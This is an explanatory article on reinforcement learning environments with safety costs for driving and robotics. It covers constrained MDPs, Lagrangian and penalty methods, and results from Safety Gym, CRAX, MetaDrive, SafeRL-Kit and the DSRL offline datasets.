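# Open reinforcement learning environments with safety constraints for autonomous driving and surgical robotics

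## How a safety limit is written into a learning environment

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical score for the results, and adjusts its behaviour to raise the score. Researchers use it to train controllers for cars and surgical robots. Trial and error on real roads or patients would cause injuries, so training usually takes place in simulation.

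A controller that collides freely in simulation may well do the same on hardware, so the simulator has to register harm in a form that the training algorithm can use. Public simulators for driving and surgery differ in how they report it. Some return a safety cost at every step, separate from the task score. Others subtract a penalty from the score or report collisions only after a run ends. This choice determines which training methods a researcher can try without rewriting the simulator.

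### One step of an environment

An environment is a simulated task, and a policy is the learned rule that chooses an action from an observation. For a car, the observation might include its speed, lane position and distances to nearby vehicles, and the action might be a steering angle and a throttle setting. For a surgical robot, the observation might be a camera image and the instrument's position, and the action might be a small movement of the instrument's tip. The environment takes the action, advances its physics by a fraction of a second, and returns a new observation and a reward, which is the score for that time step. An episode runs from a reset to an end point such as success, a crash or a time limit. The return is the sum of rewards over an episode. Over millions of steps, the training algorithm adjusts the policy, usually a neural network, to increase the expected return.

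Most environments share one programming interface, Gymnasium. Its central function, described in the documentation page Gymnasium's *Env*, is `step()`, which takes an action and returns the next observation, the reward, two flags for the end of an episode, and a dictionary called `info` for other data. Gymnasium has no separate return value for a safety cost, and developers have added one in two ways. Safety Gym, a suite introduced in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei, 2019), puts the cost inside `info`. MetaDrive, a driving environment that counts crashes as cost, does the same (MetaDrive's *Reward, Cost, Termination, and Step Information*). Safety Gym's successor, Safety-Gymnasium, instead returns six items, including the cost as a separate value, and the code sample in Safety-Gymnasium's *Basic Usage* keeps separate running totals for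 return and cost. A standard algorithm reads only the reward, so a cost inside `info` has no effect on training until somebody writes code to fetch it.

### The constrained Markov decision process

The usual mathematical model of such a task is a Markov decision process: a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to the next, and a reward function. A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) adds a cost function and a limit. The problem then reads

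$$\max_{\pi}\; J_r(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_c(\pi)\le d,$$

$$J_r(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T} r_t\Big],\qquad J_c(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T} c_t\Big].$$

Here π is the policy, r_t the reward and c_t the cost at time step t, and T the last step of the episode. E is the average over all randomness in the starting position, the simulated world's behaviour and the policy's choices. The cost limit d is the largest expected total cost a safe policy may have. Many papers also multiply later rewards and costs by a discount factor slightly below 1, so that distant events count less. An environment can have several costs, such as one for collisions and one for speeding, each with its own limit.

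Safety Gym, designed by Ray and colleagues, supplies the cost at each step but leaves the limit to the person running the experiment. How much a limit allows depends on how the cost is defined. If the cost is 1 for every time step in contact with an obstacle, a limit of 25 over a 1,000-step episode allows contact during 2.5% of the episode on average. If the cost is 1 per crash, the same limit allows an average of 25 crashes.

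Some researchers object that a separate cost function only moves the difficulty. Reward functions are already hard to write correctly, and now the designer must write a cost function too, with the risk that the policy will ignore any hazard the designer forgets. Ray and colleagues accept that costs need specifying but conjecture that they will be easier to reuse than rewards. A reward for assembling one product helps little with the next, whereas a cost for striking a person applies whatever the robot is building. Forgotten hazards remain a problem for any environment with a built-in cost, since satisfying the limit is evidence of safety only for the events that the cost records.

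### Penalties and early endings

The simplest way to express safety, which needs no CMDP, is to pick a weight w and train on the reward r_t − w·c_t. *Safety Gym* (2019), OpenAI's announcement of the suite, gives the example of a car that earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. If the pay is high enough relative to the fine, reckless driving is the best policy. Raising the fine helps, but nobody can calculate beforehand what collision rate a given fine will produce, and too large a fine can keep the car from learning anything useful.

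Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026), in *CRAX*, trained one method with a fixed weight of 1 on a suite of simulated robot tasks and judged every task against a cost limit of 25. The weight was far too small for a task that involves pushing a block past hazards, where the resulting policy had a cost of 150.8 per episode, six times the limit. It was larger than necessary for a task in which a humanoid must walk below a speed limit. There the policy had a cost of 1.0, and a less cautious method earned about 10% more return while still meeting the cost limit.

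Another common method is to end the episode when harm occurs. In CRAX, the episode ends for several of the walking robots when the torso leaves a permitted range of heights, usually because the robot has fallen. The robot forfeits all later reward, so ending early acts as a penalty equal to whatever the policy would still have earned. The penalty shrinks as the episode goes on, and a crash near the end loses almost no reward. In a task where most rewards are negative, such as one that subtracts reward for every second of travel, crashing early increases the total reward.

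Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium Terminated Truncated Step API* describes how Gymnasium split the old "done" flag into "terminated", for an ending that belongs to the task, and "truncated", for an interruption such as a time limit. Training algorithms normally assume that reward would have continued after a truncation, so an environment that labels a crash as a truncation removes most of the deterrent against crashing.

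### A limit on total cost, and a worked example

With a CMDP the designer chooses the acceptable total and leaves the weight to the algorithm. The most common way to do this is the Lagrangian method, which replaces the constrained problem with a search over the policy and a weight λ that may not be negative:

$$\max_{\pi}\,\min_{\lambda\ge 0}\; L(\pi,\lambda)=J_r(\pi)-\lambda\,\big(J_c(\pi)-d\big).$$

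Training alternates between improving the policy for the current λ and updating λ, raising it if the measured cost exceeds d and lowering it if the cost is below d.

Take two driving policies with invented figures. Policy A is fast and has a return of 320 and a cost of 3.4. Policy B is more careful, with a return of 300 and a cost of 0.9. The limit is 1, so only B is acceptable. The objective for each is

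- A: 320 − λ(3.4 − 1) = 320 − 2.4λ
- B: 300 − λ(0.9 − 1) = 300 + 0.1λ

A and B score the same when 20 = 2.5λ, that is, at λ = 8, where both score 300.8. Training moves towards A at a weight of 5, where A scores 308 and B scores 300.5, and towards B at a weight of 10, where A scores 296 and B scores 301. A designer who had fixed the penalty at 5 would have ended up with the unsafe policy and found out only after training. Fixing it at 300 as a precaution could have produced a third policy that hardly leaves the kerb. With a return of 40 and no cost, that policy scores 40, while B scores 300 − 300 × 0.9 = 30.

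The Lagrangian method brings λ to around 8 automatically, but not smoothly. Suppose λ starts at 0 and each update adds half of the excess cost. While A is ahead, each update adds 0.5 × 2.4 = 1.2, so λ reaches 8.4 after seven updates. B is then ahead, and because its cost is slightly under the limit, λ falls by 0.05 per update until it drops below 8 and A is ahead again. Real training changes a policy gradually instead of switching between two, but similar overshoot is common. One variant, PPOPID, uses a proportional-integral-derivative controller from engineering to damp the swings in λ. On the easiest CRAX tasks, Tomilin and colleagues found that PPOPID violated the limit less during training than the plain Lagrangian method on every task where either method violated it.

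Because the limit applies to expected cost, a controller can satisfy it while sometimes following a policy that would violate it alone. A controller that runs A in 4% of episodes and B in the other 96% has an expected cost of 0.04 × 3.4 + 0.96 × 0.9 = 1.0, which is exactly the limit, and an expected return of 300.8, which is higher than B's. A limit of this kind is informative about single episodes only if it is small. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) shows that the probability that an episode contains any unsafe state is at most the expected number of unsafe states in it. An expected count of 0.01 therefore guarantees that no more than 1% of episodes contain an unsafe state, but an expected count of 25 guarantees nothing about that probability, because the bound is above 1.

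### Limits at every step

A state-wise constraint must hold at every time step, not just on average over an episode. *State-wise Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2023) defines it as a requirement that the cost of every transition stay at or below a threshold w. The paper's main example is collision avoidance for a car. Whether two vehicles overlap depends on where they are now, so safe driving over the previous kilometre cannot offset a collision. In another example, a robot holding a glass may release it only above a stable surface. The threshold can also change over time, and Wachi and colleagues mention a speed limit that varies along a route.

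A limit on the expected total cost is equivalent to a state-wise limit if costs are never negative and the limit is zero, because the cost must then be zero at every step with probability 1. Otherwise, a state-wise limit is much harder for a Lagrangian method to meet, because one weight for the whole episode no longer suffices. The weight should be large when a car is about to hit something and zero on an empty road. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (May 2026) belongs to a line of work that gives each state its own weight. It states the safety condition as h(x_t) ≤ 0 for all t, where h is zero or negative in safe states and positive in all others.

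Zhao and colleagues also separate methods by when the constraint holds. Some methods aim only for a safe final policy and allow any number of violations during training, which is harmless if all the training happens in a simulator. Others keep every intermediate policy safe, but they need more prior knowledge or explore more slowly. A surgical robot that continues to learn on hardware would need a method of the second kind.

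### Safety filters

A safety filter works on the action and leaves the reward alone. The policy proposes an action, the filter predicts whether it is safe, and an unsafe action never reaches the motors. In the survey by Zhao and colleagues, one filter draws new actions from the policy until a learned predictor of future cost approves one. Others compute the smallest correction that restores safety:

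$$\min_{a}\;\tfrac12\lVert a-a_{\text{proposed}}\rVert^2\quad\text{subject to } a \text{ being safe.}$$

An action often counts as "safe" if it respects a control barrier function, a quantity that is positive in safe states and may shrink by at most a set fraction per step. If the quantity is the distance to an obstacle and the fraction is 20%, a car 10 metres away must still be at least 8 metres away after one step and 6.4 metres away after two, so it has to slow down as it approaches.

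A safety filter's guarantee depends on its predictions. A barrier function gives a guarantee if the equations of motion are known, or if a learned model of the unknown part has correct uncertainty estimates. A filter with a learned cost predictor loses its guarantee wherever the predictor is wrong. Environments can make these methods easier to study by giving controllers access to the physics. Yuan, Hall and colleagues (2021), in *safe-control-gym*, extended the standard interface so that a controller can query the equations of motion and the constraints, and researchers can apply repeatable disturbances to the sensors, the motors or the robot's mass. These disturbances should reveal filters that are safe only when their model of the physics is exact.

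### From Safety Gym to CRAX

The format of a reward and a separate cost predates Safety Gym, which gave it a common set of tasks in 2019. Safety Gym has three robots: Point, which turns and moves in a plane; Car, which has two driven wheels; and Doggo, which has four legs. They reach goals, press buttons or push boxes in a cluttered arena. Five kinds of object can carry a cost: marked danger zones, fragile vases, fixed pillars, wrong buttons and moving "gremlins". In the 18 constrained environments, the cost is 1 at any step with an unsafe contact and 0 otherwise. Ray and colleagues set the cost limit at 25 for episodes of 1,000 steps, and this limit is still commonly used.

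Their results showed how much the limit reduces return. On a scale where PPO, an unconstrained algorithm, scores 1.0 for both return and violation, PPO with a Lagrangian weight scored 0.24 for return and 0.026 for violation. Constrained Policy Optimization, which solves for a new penalty at each update, scored 0.784 for return and 0.593 for violation. They also reported the average cost over all of training, since two runs that end with equally safe policies can differ widely in how many accidents they had during training.

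In *Safety-Gymnasium*, the successor from Peking University, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2023) rebuilt the tasks on a current version of the MuJoCo physics engine and added robots, speed limits, camera input and tasks for several robots at once. They also published 16 training algorithms.

CRAX, from Eindhoven University of Technology, followed in June 2026. It has eight tasks at three levels of difficulty, and five types of constraint. Its physics simulation and training loop run together on a graphics processor. On three tasks shared by both suites, it reached 25 to 180 times Safety-Gymnasium's peak speed.

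| Constraint | Source of the cost | Cost at one time step |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | Touching an obstacle or entering a danger zone | A fixed amount per contact; in a round zone, an amount that grows from the edge to the centre |
| Velocity | Exceeding a speed limit | A fixed amount while above the limit |
| Height | Rising above a ceiling | An amount proportional to the excess height |
| Contact | Putting a restricted foot on the floor | A fixed amount per foot |
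| Boundary | Leaving the permitted region | A fixed amount while outside |

Tomilin and colleagues trained seven safe-learning methods, plus unconstrained PPO for reference, for 500 million steps per run with a cost limit of 25. None of the seven was best in every respect. The Lagrangian version of PPO met the limit in 23 of the 24 combinations of task and level but had the best safe return in only two. P3O, which increases its penalty step by step while the agent exceeds the limit, had the best safe return in eight but broke the limit in 29% of cases. At the hardest level of the navigation task, both methods stayed within the limit, but P3O earned a return of 56.0 and the Lagrangian method earned 7.0.

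The ranking deserves some caution. A cost of 24.9 counts as safe and 25.1 as unsafe, and on the easiest navigation task that difference alone disqualified the method with the highest return. Tuning also matters, since changing one general PPO setting unrelated to safety raised the return of three methods on the block-pushing task from between 25 and 34 to about 81. When Tomilin and colleagues tightened the limit from 25 to 15, the Lagrangian method lost far more return than it gained when they loosened the limit to 35.

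These suites use abstract robots and do not simulate driving or surgery. Safety Gym's Car is a small wheeled robot in an arena without lanes, traffic or right of way, and the only arm in CRAX has two links and moves in a plane, with no tissue to damage. Ray and colleagues described their environments as inspired by practical robot safety problems, not as exact simulations of them. Good results there show that a method can trade return against a cost signal, but testing whether it can handle a pedestrian, or a drill near the spinal cord, requires environments that model those things.

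### What "open" requires

An environment is open, for practical purposes, if a stranger can run it, change it and repeat a published result. The first requirement is public code with a licence that permits use and modification. Without a licence, copyright restricts both, even if anyone can read the code. Ecosyste.ms' index page for the *safety-gymnasium* repository lists the Apache 2.0 licence, which allows both. Tomilin and colleagues put the CRAX code on GitHub but name no licence in their paper, so a prospective user would need to check the repository.

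An environment's data must be available as well as its code. Abstract suites need no outside data because they generate their arenas at random. A driving environment, however, may rely on maps and recorded traffic, and a surgical environment such as SonoGym, which simulates ultrasound-guided spinal surgery, may rely on models of patients' anatomy. If those files are private or their terms of use forbid the intended work, public code is of little use.

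Finally, the environment should not depend on a closed service, such as a paid cloud simulator or a licence server, that its owner can withdraw. Gronauer (2022) built the 16 environments of Bullet-Safety-Gym on PyBullet, a freely available physics engine. Safety-Gymnasium's tasks with robotic hands run on Isaac Gym, a separate simulator from Nvidia, so the Apache licence does not cover everything a user has to install. An open environment can also become hard to use as it ages. Safety Gym's code is still public but has become hard to install, because it depends on a 2019 version of a connector to MuJoCo, which the connector's maintainers stopped updating after 2021.

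## MetaDrive: a driving environment that counts crashes as cost

MetaDrive is an open driving simulator with lanes, junctions and traffic. One of its standard tasks has a built-in cost for crashes, so constrained methods can use it unchanged. Li, Peng and colleagues (2021) presented the simulator in *MetaDrive* mainly as a tool for studying generalisation, because a policy trained in one town often fails in another. It therefore generates new roads at random instead of using a few hand-made towns, and its graphics are kept simple for speed. Li and colleagues measured about 300 frames per second on an ordinary PC, and MetaDrive's current documentation gives up to 1,500. If one frame is one time step, simulating 500,000 steps takes less than half an hour even at the older speed, not counting the time needed to train the network.

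The code has an Apache 2.0 licence and builds on free graphics and physics engines. Some of the 3D car models have a licence that forbids commercial use, and the recorded traffic that users can load is subject to its owners' terms.

### Roads, traffic and obstacles

Each map consists of blocks, which are short pieces of road, such as a straight, a curve, a slip road, a roundabout or a junction, with sockets where other blocks can attach. The generator picks a block type and its dimensions at random, then turns the block so that one of its sockets meets a free socket on the existing road. If the new block would overlap the existing road, the generator discards it and tries another. After a set number of failures, it also removes the previous block and continues from there.

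A random seed determines each road, so researchers can keep test roads separate from training roads. The code sample in MetaDrive's *Environments* uses seeds 1000 to 1999 for training and seeds 0 to 199 for testing.

The other cars do not learn. They set their acceleration with the Intelligent Driver Model, a formula based on a car's speed and the gap to the car ahead, and follow rules for lane changes and emergency stops. By default, each car waits at its starting point until the policy's car comes near, which makes an encounter likely. In another mode, the cars drive from the start and reappear after reaching their destinations. A density setting controls the number of cars. Over ten sample maps, the default of 0.1 gives an average of 8 cars per map, and 0.5 gives 43.

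The safe-driving task adds traffic cones, crash barriers and broken-down cars at random places on the road, so the policy often has to change lanes or brake hard. The setting `accident_prob`, which ranges from 0 to 1, controls the number of obstacles. Despite its name, it is not the probability of an accident, and the number of obstacles is not proportional to it. A sample map of five curves has 12 obstacles at a setting of 0.1 and 27 at 1. Two papers that train in MetaDrive may use tasks of quite different difficulty, and readers can only tell if the papers report this setting and the traffic density.

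### Observations and reward

The policy sets steering and acceleration or braking ten times per simulated second. In the standard experiments, its input is a list of numbers, including 240 that imitate readings from a lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser beams. Each reading gives the distance to the nearest obstacle in one direction, up to 50 metres. Other numbers describe the car's speed, heading, steering and distance from the road's edges, and the rest give the positions of the next checkpoints on the route, which are about 50 metres apart. The simulator can also supply camera images and a top-down map, but Li and colleagues found that policies learned more slowly from them.

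The reward at time step t is

$$R_t = c_1\,(d_t-d_{t-1}) + c_2\,\frac{v_t}{v_{\max}} + R_{\text{term}},$$

where d_t is the car's position along its lane in metres, v_t is its speed and v_max is 80 km/h. The weights are c₁ = 1 and c₂ = 0.1. The term R_term is zero until the last step of the episode, when it replaces the other two terms. It is +10 if the car has reached its destination and −5 if the episode ends in a crash or off the road.

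At 80 km/h a car covers 2.2 metres per step and earns a reward of about 2.3. At 40 km/h it earns half as much per step but takes twice as many steps to cover the same distance. The speed term therefore adds about 4.5 per 100 metres at any speed, although it is meant to encourage fast driving. There is still a reason to drive fast, because the training algorithms discount each later reward by a factor of 0.99 per step and an episode may have a time limit. The undiscounted return that papers report is close to the number of metres driven, so a return of 300 means somewhat under 300 metres of progress.

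### What adds cost and what ends the episode

Most MetaDrive tasks end at the first crash. In the safe-driving task, the car continues after hitting a vehicle or an object, in both the 2021 paper and the current version. Otherwise, an episode could contain at most one crash, and there would be little total cost to limit. Other events still end the episode. The table gives the current defaults for generated roads, from the code in MetaDrive's documentation.

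| Event | Cost | Ends a safe-driving episode? |
|---|---|---|
| Crash with another vehicle | 1 | No |
| Crash with an object such as a cone | 1 | No |
| Leaving the road | 1 | Yes |
| Hitting a building | None | Yes |
| Hitting a person | None | Yes |
| Reaching the destination | None | Yes |
| Reaching the step limit, if there is one | None | Yes |

Li and colleagues listed sidewalks and buildings among the collisions that add cost. The current cost function doesn't check for either separately, although a car that drives onto the sidewalk has usually left the road too. The function checks whether the car has left the road, then whether it has hit a vehicle, then whether it has hit an object, and stops at the first match. A car that hits a cone while leaving the road therefore gets a cost of 1 for that step, not 2. The paper defines cost per time step, so by that definition a long scrape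 along another car adds more cost than a brief knock.

Crashes also lower the reward. In the documented reward function, a step with a vehicle or object crash gets −5 instead of the usual reward, and the description of the safe-driving task mentions no change to this. An algorithm trained only on the reward, without the separate cost, is therefore still penalized for crashes.

The sign of the cost is worth checking in any code copied from the documentation. The example for the safe-driving task sets the cost of hitting an object to −5, apparently to show that users can adjust it. With a negative cost, every cone the car hits would lower the car's total cost and leave room under the limit for more crashes with other cars.

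### The original safe-driving experiment

In 2021 Li and colleagues trained five online methods for 500,000 steps each and repeated each experiment five times. Four of the methods combined a standard algorithm, either PPO or soft actor-critic (SAC), with either a fixed penalty or the Lagrangian method. SAC reuses stored experience and so needs fewer steps. The fifth method was Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO). The constrained methods had a cost limit of 1.

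For comparison, they trained two policies on 36,000 recorded steps of human driving, one with behaviour cloning and one with conservative Q-learning. The drivers in these recordings reached their destination 97% of the time. Behaviour cloning copies the recorded actions. Conservative Q-learning also learns from the recorded rewards, and gives low value estimates to actions the drivers did not take. Later researchers have collected much larger sets of MetaDrive trajectories for this kind of offline learning.

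| Method | Return | Cost per episode | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC, fixed penalty | 327.1 | 3.38 | 80.1% |
| PPO, fixed penalty | 197.3 | 3.33 | 20.7% |
| SAC, Lagrangian | 324.2 | 1.90 | 71.4% |
| PPO, Lagrangian | 269.5 | 1.82 | 47.7% |
| CPO | 194.1 | 1.71 | 21.0% |
| Behaviour cloning | 101.6 | 1.00 | 1% |
| Conservative Q-learning | 156.4 | 6.82 | 11% |

None of the constrained methods met the cost limit in testing. The Lagrangian and CPO policies averaged costs of 1.71 to 1.90, which is 71% to 90% above the limit. Li and colleagues describe the Lagrangian version of SAC as satisfying the constraint during training, so at least part of its excess cost in testing probably comes from the unfamiliar maps. CPO had the lowest cost of the three, but its ranking is unreliable because its runs differed so much (a spread of 1.02 in cost and 109 in return).

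The Lagrangian method made SAC safer. Cost fell by 44% and return by less than 1%, but the success rate dropped from 80% to 71%. Return mostly measures distance, so a car that fails shortly before its destination loses little return. With PPO, the Lagrangian version was better than the fixed penalty on all three measures.

Behaviour cloning was the only method to stay within the limit, with a cost of exactly 1.00, but it reached the destination in 1% of episodes. Its return corresponds to about 100 metres of driving. These figures are consistent with a car that drives a short way and then leaves the road, which ends the episode after a single cost of 1. A limit of 1 therefore allows a policy to run off the road in every episode, provided it hits nothing first. A lower limit or a higher cost for leaving the road would rule out such a policy.

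The numbers come from an early version of the simulator. Li and colleagues note that their results for multi-car tasks already differed from those in one of their previous papers because of updates to MetaDrive, which has had further releases since.

### New maps and recorded roads

A policy can be safe on the maps it was trained on but unsafe on new ones. Li and colleagues trained PPO, with the fixed penalty and with the Lagrangian method, on different numbers of maps. With few training maps, both versions had high costs on new maps even when their training costs were low. Training on more maps reduced the cost on new ones.

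Training PPO policies on more generated maps raised their success rates on new generated maps, but not on real road layouts. Li and colleagues rebuilt 1,000 scenes for training and 100 for testing from traffic recordings published by Waymo, which operates driverless cars. They ran policies trained on increasing numbers of generated maps on the 100 test scenes.

In another experiment, Li and colleagues trained SAC on sets of 100 scenes, of which 0%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 100% were recorded by Waymo and the rest were generated. The success rate on the Waymo test set rose with the share of Waymo scenes, but the success rate during training fell. This suggests that the recorded scenes are harder than the generated ones.

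These results are limited evidence about safety because they measure how often the car reaches its destination, not its cost. The test scenes were also carefully chosen, while the training scenes were raw data with some faulty cases. Li and colleagues suspect this is why policies trained on more than 100 recorded scenes did slightly better in testing than in training. The recorded cars also repeat their original paths whatever the policy does. If the policy's car brakes where the original driver did not, the car behind may run into it, and the simulator counts a crash that a human driver would have avoided. The current version can make the recorded traffic react, and a companion tool, ScenarioNet, converts recordings from several sources into MetaDrive's format.

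The failure on Waymo scenes reflects only the different roads and traffic, because both sets of roads were in the same simulator with the same car physics. Li and colleagues interpret it as a gap between simulation and reality, but a physical car would add differences in sensors, tyres and delays.

### SafeRL-Kit: aiming for zero cost

A cost limit of 1 still allows one crash per episode. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) argued in *SafeRL-Kit* that driving policies should aim for zero cost, and published a toolkit of methods for achieving it. They compared the methods on two driving tasks. In SpeedLimit, a small race car earns reward for driving forward and incurs a cost of 1 at every step above 1.5 metres per second. The other task is MetaDrive with twice the original traffic density and a cost of 1 at each step in which the car collides or is off the road. They kept MetaDrive's reward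 penalty for crashes because, they wrote, a policy could hardly learn to drive without it.

All the methods extend TD3, an algorithm that, like SAC, learns from stored experience, and they restrain it in different ways:

- Safety Layer predicts the cost of the next step with a linear model and shifts an unsafe action to the nearest one that the model considers safe.
- Recovery RL trains a second policy to reduce risk, which takes over whenever the predicted risk is too high.
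- The off-policy Lagrangian method uses one weight for the cost, as described earlier.
- Feasible Actor-Critic trains a network to choose a separate weight for each state.
- Exact Penalty Optimization, the toolkit's new method, uses a fixed weight but applies it only to the part of the predicted cost above the limit.

In the earlier example with two driving policies and a cost limit of 1, an ordinary penalty of 300 per unit of cost reduced the careful policy's score from 300 to 30. An exact penalty with the same weight leaves that score at 300, because the policy is within the limit, and subtracts 300 × 2.4 = 720 from the score of the fast policy, whose cost is 2.4 too high. In theory, the designer therefore no longer has to worry about setting the weight too high. But the weight must be at least as large as the one at which the Lagrangian method would settle, which nobody knows beforehand.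 Zhang and colleagues used 5 and recommend searching for a suitable value above that.

Most of the methods used a limit of 0.1 on the predicted future cost, discounted by 0.99 per step. A crash that is certain to happen 100 steps ahead would add 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37 to that prediction, so the limit rules out any state from which a crash within 100 steps is certain. It still allows a 10% chance of a crash at the next step. The predictions come from a neural network and may be wrong.

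| Method | SpeedLimit: cost per episode | MetaDrive: success rate | MetaDrive: cost per episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety Layer | 76.3 | 73% | 12.9 |
| Recovery RL | 187.1 | 78% | 14.2 |
| Off-policy Lagrangian | 7.3 | 74% | 9.2 |
| Feasible Actor-Critic | 7.8 | 68% | 3.3 |
| Exact Penalty Optimization | 5.4 | 73% | 4.3 |

No method reached zero cost on either task. Safety Layer and Recovery RL did worst, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to prediction errors in both methods and, for Safety Layer, to looking only one step ahead. A car travelling too fast may have no safe action left by the time the next step looks dangerous. Feasible Actor-Critic had the lowest cost in MetaDrive but was sensitive to how quickly its weights changed. The exact penalty had nearly as low a cost and a slightly higher success rate, with only one fixed weight to choose. These costs are not comparable with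 the original experiment's 1.71 to 1.90, since the traffic was denser and the training lasted 1,000,000 steps.

The 2022 toolkit paper gave no MetaDrive figures for TD3 without a constraint, which made it hard to judge how much the methods had improved safety. A follow-up, *Evaluating Model-free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-critical Tasks* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), supplied them. It compared methods on six tasks, one of them in MetaDrive, and reported the percentage of steps with a cost. In MetaDrive, unconstrained TD3 had a cost at 3.81% of steps in testing. Recovery RL reduced this to 2.83%, Safety Layer to 2.59%, the Lagrangian method to 1.85% and Feasible Actor-Critic to 0.66%. Feasible Actor-Critic also had a lower task score than unconstrained TD3, 0.69 compared with 0.80.

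The same paper introduced Unrolling Safety Layer, which trains a policy with the exact penalty and then adjusts each proposed action up to 20 times, each time in the direction that most reduces the predicted cost. It had a cost at 0.85% of steps and a task score of 0.73. It was the safest method on most of the other tasks, but not in MetaDrive. The adjustments made each decision about five times slower, at 2.5 milliseconds, which is still short compared with the 100 milliseconds between MetaDrive's time steps.

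Zhang and colleagues also tested setting the limit on total episode cost to zero. On a pole-balancing task, CPO and two Lagrangian methods under this limit either stopped improving or still ended with a positive cost. Unrolling Safety Layer, which limits the predicted cost in every state, learned a reasonable policy and ended with zero cost.

### Training many cars at once

MetaDrive also has tasks in which learned policies drive all the cars, with 40 at a roundabout or 30 at a junction without traffic lights. By default, a crash ends the run of the car involved, as in most MetaDrive tasks. Training therefore discourages crashes even if the algorithm never uses a cost.

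Hazra, Dasgupta and Dey (2025), in *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, used these tasks to test a new penalty method, IP3O. Most penalty methods act only once the cost exceeds the limit. Hazra and colleagues wanted the policy to have a reason to keep away from the limit as well, and used the function

$$p(x)=\begin{cases}x & \text{if } x\ge 0\\ \alpha\,(e^{x/\alpha}-1) & \text{if } x<0,\end{cases}$$

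where x is the estimated cost minus the limit. Above the limit the penalty rises in proportion to the excess. Below it the penalty is negative and so acts as a bonus, which can never exceed α. With α = 0.5, a policy whose cost is 0.5 below the limit gets a bonus of 0.32, and further caution adds at most another 0.18. Without this ceiling, a policy might earn more by standing still than by reaching its goal.

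In MetaDrive, Hazra and colleagues trained for 2,000 episodes and compared their method with multi-car versions of PPO and P3O. The total reward of all cars was about the same for the three methods. They treated reward as the main objective in this test, and comparing rewards cannot show whether the new penalty reduced crashes. Their experiments with single robots are better evidence of its effect on safety. In Safety-Gymnasium's speed-limit tasks and in Bullet-Safety-Gym, their method had the fewest violations overall among the methods tested.

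### Images, pedestrians and cyclists

Li and colleagues acknowledged that MetaDrive's images are less realistic than those of simulators such as CARLA, which aims for photographic quality. MetaDrive is therefore a poor test for a car that has to recognise hazards from camera images. The lower realism matters little for policies that use the lidar-like distances, such as those in the original safe-driving experiment and in SafeRL-Kit.

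The cost function also covers only part of driving safety. It assigns no cost to speeding, following too closely or running a red light. A policy can pass within centimetres of other cars at 80 km/h and still have a cost of zero.

The scenes MetaDrive generated in 2021 had no pedestrians or cyclists, a limitation Li and colleagues noted. MetaDrive now partly supports pedestrians. The current code can detect that a car has hit a person and end the episode. For recorded scenes, the documentation lists a reward penalty of 1 for hitting a person, the same as for hitting a vehicle. It also lists a default cost of 1 for hitting a person, but the cost function for generated roads never uses that setting, and the reward function for those roads has no penalty for hitting a person. There is no separate cost for hitting a cyclist. The description of the safe-driving task still mentions only traffic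 vehicles and obstacles. A researcher who adds pedestrians to that task must also extend the cost function, or the car could hit a person and the recorded cost would still be zero.

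## Learning safe driving from recorded trajectories: the DSRL datasets

Most of the MetaDrive policies described so far learned by driving in the simulator and crashing there. Offline learning instead trains a policy on a fixed set of stored trajectories, which record at each step what a car observed, what it did, and the reward and cost that followed. Training involves no further driving, so it cannot cause a new crash, but the finished policy may still crash when it drives for the first time.

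DSRL (Datasets for Safe Reinforcement Learning), from Carnegie Mellon University and Google DeepMind, is a common test of such methods. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2023) introduced it in *Datasets and Benchmarks for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* because existing offline learning datasets recorded rewards but no costs. The figures below come from the journal version of the same title (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2024). DSRL holds over 75,000 trajectories from 38 tasks. Nine of the tasks, with 9,000 trajectories, are in MetaDrive, and the rest are robot tasks from Safety-Gymnasium and Bullet-Safety-Gym.

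### Situations missing from the data

Many offline methods train a network to estimate the future reward and future cost of any action in any state. The recordings provide evidence only for actions that the recorded drivers took. If no recorded car overtook on a tight bend, the network still produces an estimate for overtaking there. That estimate may be far too optimistic, so training favours overtaking. An online policy would try it, crash and correct the estimate, but an offline policy doesn't drive during training, so the error remains when it is deployed.

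A cost limit makes such errors more serious. As Liu and colleagues point out, a small error in estimated reward rarely changes how well an ordinary offline policy performs, whereas an error in estimated cost can put a policy on the wrong side of the limit. The Lagrangian method, for example, uses the estimated cost to decide how much weight to give cost in training. If the true cost is 30, the limit is 20 and the network's estimate is 15, the weight falls when it should rise, and the policy becomes unsafe. If the true cost is 5 and the estimate is 25, the weight keeps rising and the car may hardly move.

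Liu and colleagues altered the datasets to test how much the data matter, but reported these tests only for the robot tasks. Most methods had higher costs when they learned from fewer trajectories. The researchers also removed the low-cost trajectories with the highest rewards, so that high reward mostly came with high cost. On the Bullet-Safety-Gym tasks, this usually produced policies with high reward and high cost. In a third test, they relabelled up to 10% of the high-cost trajectories as having low cost and high reward. Some methods then lost much of their reward and violated the cost limit more.

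### How DSRL's trajectories came about

Liu and colleagues first trained policies online with seven safe-learning algorithms, including CPO and Lagrangian versions of PPO and SAC. They wrote their own implementations because they thought many earlier ones performed worse than the methods could. They cite Safety Gym's version of CPO as an example, which is a reason for caution about CPO's poor safety results there.

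During training, the DSRL team gradually raised or lowered the cost limit, so the same algorithm drove cautiously at some times and recklessly at others. They also kept some randomness in the policies' actions to make the trajectories more varied. They then plotted every trajectory by its total cost and total reward, and filtered out some of those in the crowded parts of the plot. As a result, rare combinations, such as a fast drive without violations, make up a larger share of the dataset than of the original driving, and the share of crashes in DSRL does not measure how often any driver crashes.

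For MetaDrive, however, the recorded cars follow the Intelligent Driver Model, according to the paper's appendix. This is the same rule-based formula that controls the background traffic, with settings that make the cars more or less aggressive. The paper does not explain how this fits with its general description, in which the drivers are learned experts. Under either account, the data come from programs driving in a simulator and include no human driving or recordings from real roads.

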